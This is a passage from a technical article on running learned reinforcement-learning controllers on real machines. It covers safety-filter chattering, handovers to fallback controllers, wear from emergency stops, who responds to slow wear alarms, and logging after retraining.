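In the overnight tests, the policies ran without further training. In the 74-turn configuration, beam losses rose gradually, but no interlock acted. About 30 minutes of retraining the next day brought the losses back almost to zero. Losses stayed low in the other two configurations, for which the researchers had set the policy a stricter target. Lost protons are not mechanical wear, but the case shows how a slow change can stay below every threshold and go unnoticed until someone looks at the trend.

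A travel counter would have been useful here too. The main coil's magnetic field took about 60 seconds to settle after each change in current. To shorten this to ten seconds, the researchers briefly changed the current by twice the intended amount, then brought it back. A step of 0.05 amperes therefore moved the current by 0.15 amperes in total. Haj Tahar and colleagues do not report whether this affected the power supply's life.

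### When protection adds wear

A safety filter can cause unwanted chattering, in which commands switch rapidly because the controller keeps pushing the machine towards a limit and the filter keeps pushing it back. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this on a small real drone that had to follow a path extending beyond its permitted area. The drone used a conventional controller, but a learned controller that kept pushing towards a limit could cause the same problem.

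| | No filter | Standard filter | Filter that minimizes ten steps of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of the commands | 2.59 | 30.26 | 6.18 |
| Steps corrected, out of 497 | none | 76 | 194 |

The standard filter made the commands change almost 12 times as fast. The other filter reduced the chatter by also counting its predicted corrections over the next ten steps. However, it intervened more than twice as often, and in simulation it took about 60% more computing time.

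Sensor noise makes chatter worse in filters that use control barrier functions. These filters let a machine approach a limit only at a speed that falls as the limit gets closer. To do this, they calculate how fast the distance is changing, which amplifies noise. In *The Space-Time Transform*, Malik (2026) simulated an object heading for a boundary, with noisy measurements of its position and speed. One such filter stopped the object in time in all 50 runs, but its command changed by about a quarter of the full range at each step. Malik warns of gearbox fatigue, overheating and resonance on real robots, though the simulation did not include these effects.

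Smoothing inside the filter's own calculation cut the total movement of the commands by 99%, with the same safety record. It also weakens the guarantee, because the object may go slightly past the boundary, and more smoothing allows it to go further. In Malik's test, smoothing the measurements before they reached the filter made the filter's formula independent of the command, so the filter could not correct anything and the object crossed the boundary in every run.

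Besides noise, chatter can come from states in which a control barrier function safety filter approves any command, according to *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024). The paper tests three remedies on a real drone.

Handovers between controllers can add load cycles in the same way. Suppose each handover to the fallback controller and back puts the hypothetical pump shaft through one 80 MPa cycle. The shaft's daily allowance covers about 418 such cycles. If control passes back and forth every three minutes, the shaft goes through 480 cycles a day and exceeds its allowance, even if neither controller does any other damage.

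One remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching to the fallback controller and for switching back. A cooling plant could switch to the fallback when the water reaches 8 °C and return to the learned controller only below 7 °C. The drawback is that the learned controller stays off while the water cools from 8 to 7 °C, although it was allowed to run in that range as the water warmed.

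Another remedy is a minimum dwell time, during which the fallback controller must stay in charge. Jäger and colleagues include one in the delivery robot's switching rule. With a dwell time of 30 minutes, the pump shaft would go through at most 48 handover cycles a day, or 11% of its allowance. But ten handovers a day would leave the fallback controller in charge for at least five hours, and the owner would lose the learned controller's savings for that time. In the cooling trials, Trane had to turn learned control back on by hand after staff switched it off, which prevents rapid handovers but takes up people's time.

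Engineers can also make the transfer smooth by blending the two controllers' commands:

u = (1 − σ) u_learned + σ u_fallback

As σ rises from 0 to 1, control passes gradually to the fallback controller. If the learned controller commands a valve opening of 80% and the fallback commands 40%, a one-minute transfer avoids a sudden 40-point jump. But the rejected controller keeps some influence for that minute, which could be too long in an emergency. Jäger and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper that a blend is also harder to prove safe and that the two commands can cancel each other out. For example, if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average of their commands steers straight into it.

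The force that pushes a machine back from a limit needs the same care. In *Real-Time Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Force Control*, Sambhus, Gokce and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on a real motor that swung a 22.6 kg weight. An emergency stop cut off the motor commands if the arm moved more than 0.35 radians from the centre. To keep the arm from getting that far, the system pushed it back with a constant current at 0.25 radians. The researchers chose the strength of this push to prevent rapid oscillation at the boundary. The policy trained for 21 hours, including 12 overnight with nobody present.

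A sudden stop also loads the machine. If an emergency stop took the pump shaft from 0 to 160 MPa and back, it would do as much fatigue damage as 32 cycles of 80 MPa, and 13 stops would use up the day's allowance. Preventing an accident is clearly worth one such stop. But when the only problem is slow wear, there is time to reduce the load gradually or hand over to the old controller at a quiet moment.

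### Who acts on a slow alarm

A trip stops the machine automatically, but someone has to decide how to respond to a wear alarm. The operator on duty is often the wrong person, because the plant is running well, nothing needs attention within the hour, and the operator may have no authority to change the controller. A maintenance engineer can judge whether the calculated wear is plausible and inspect the part. A control engineer can find out which commands cause the wear. The owner has to decide whether the savings are worth a shorter equipment life.

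The owner should name these people and set a deadline before the learned controller takes over. For example, the alarm could go to the maintenance engineer, and control could return to the old program if nobody has approved the extra wear within seven days. The invented shaft would lose about 2% of its life in that week. A yearly inspection would come too late, because the shaft would break after 353 days.

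Some faults still need a person who can act quickly. Sambhus and colleagues watched their motor by video and could switch it off by phone. They worried that the position sensor might slip and give the automatic limits false readings.

### After retraining or an update

Retraining does not undo wear, so if the pump shaft has used 2% of its life under one policy, its wear counter must continue from 2% under the next. But the old policy's daily wear rate no longer predicts how long the shaft will last, and earlier test results apply only to the old policy.

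The cyclotron results show that a policy's good behaviour may not carry over to a new configuration. The policy for 73 turns had caused no interlock events after it settled. When the researchers used it as the starting point for 74 turns, training took longer and caused more interlock events than in any other configuration. Both the machine and the policy had changed, so the results do not show the effect of retraining alone.

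Protection outside the learned controller can remain valid when engineers retrain it. A minimum-cycle timer works with any learned controller. In a Simplex arrangement, the safe region depends on the machine and the fallback controller, so retraining the learned controller does not change it. Engineers have to recalculate the region if they change the fallback controller or if the machine's behavior no longer matches the original calculation. A detector of unfamiliar conditions needs new reference data whenever the training data change.

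Updates to other software can also bring back a problem that engineers had already solved. In Menlo's humanoid robot, the order in which motor readings arrived contributed to the vibration, so an update to the communication software could change that order and cause the vibration again.

Each log entry should record the versions of the policy and the surrounding software, the command the policy proposed, and the command the machine received. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends that training use the action actually carried out. Otherwise, a retrained policy could learn that a harmful command was safe, because a shield had replaced it every time.
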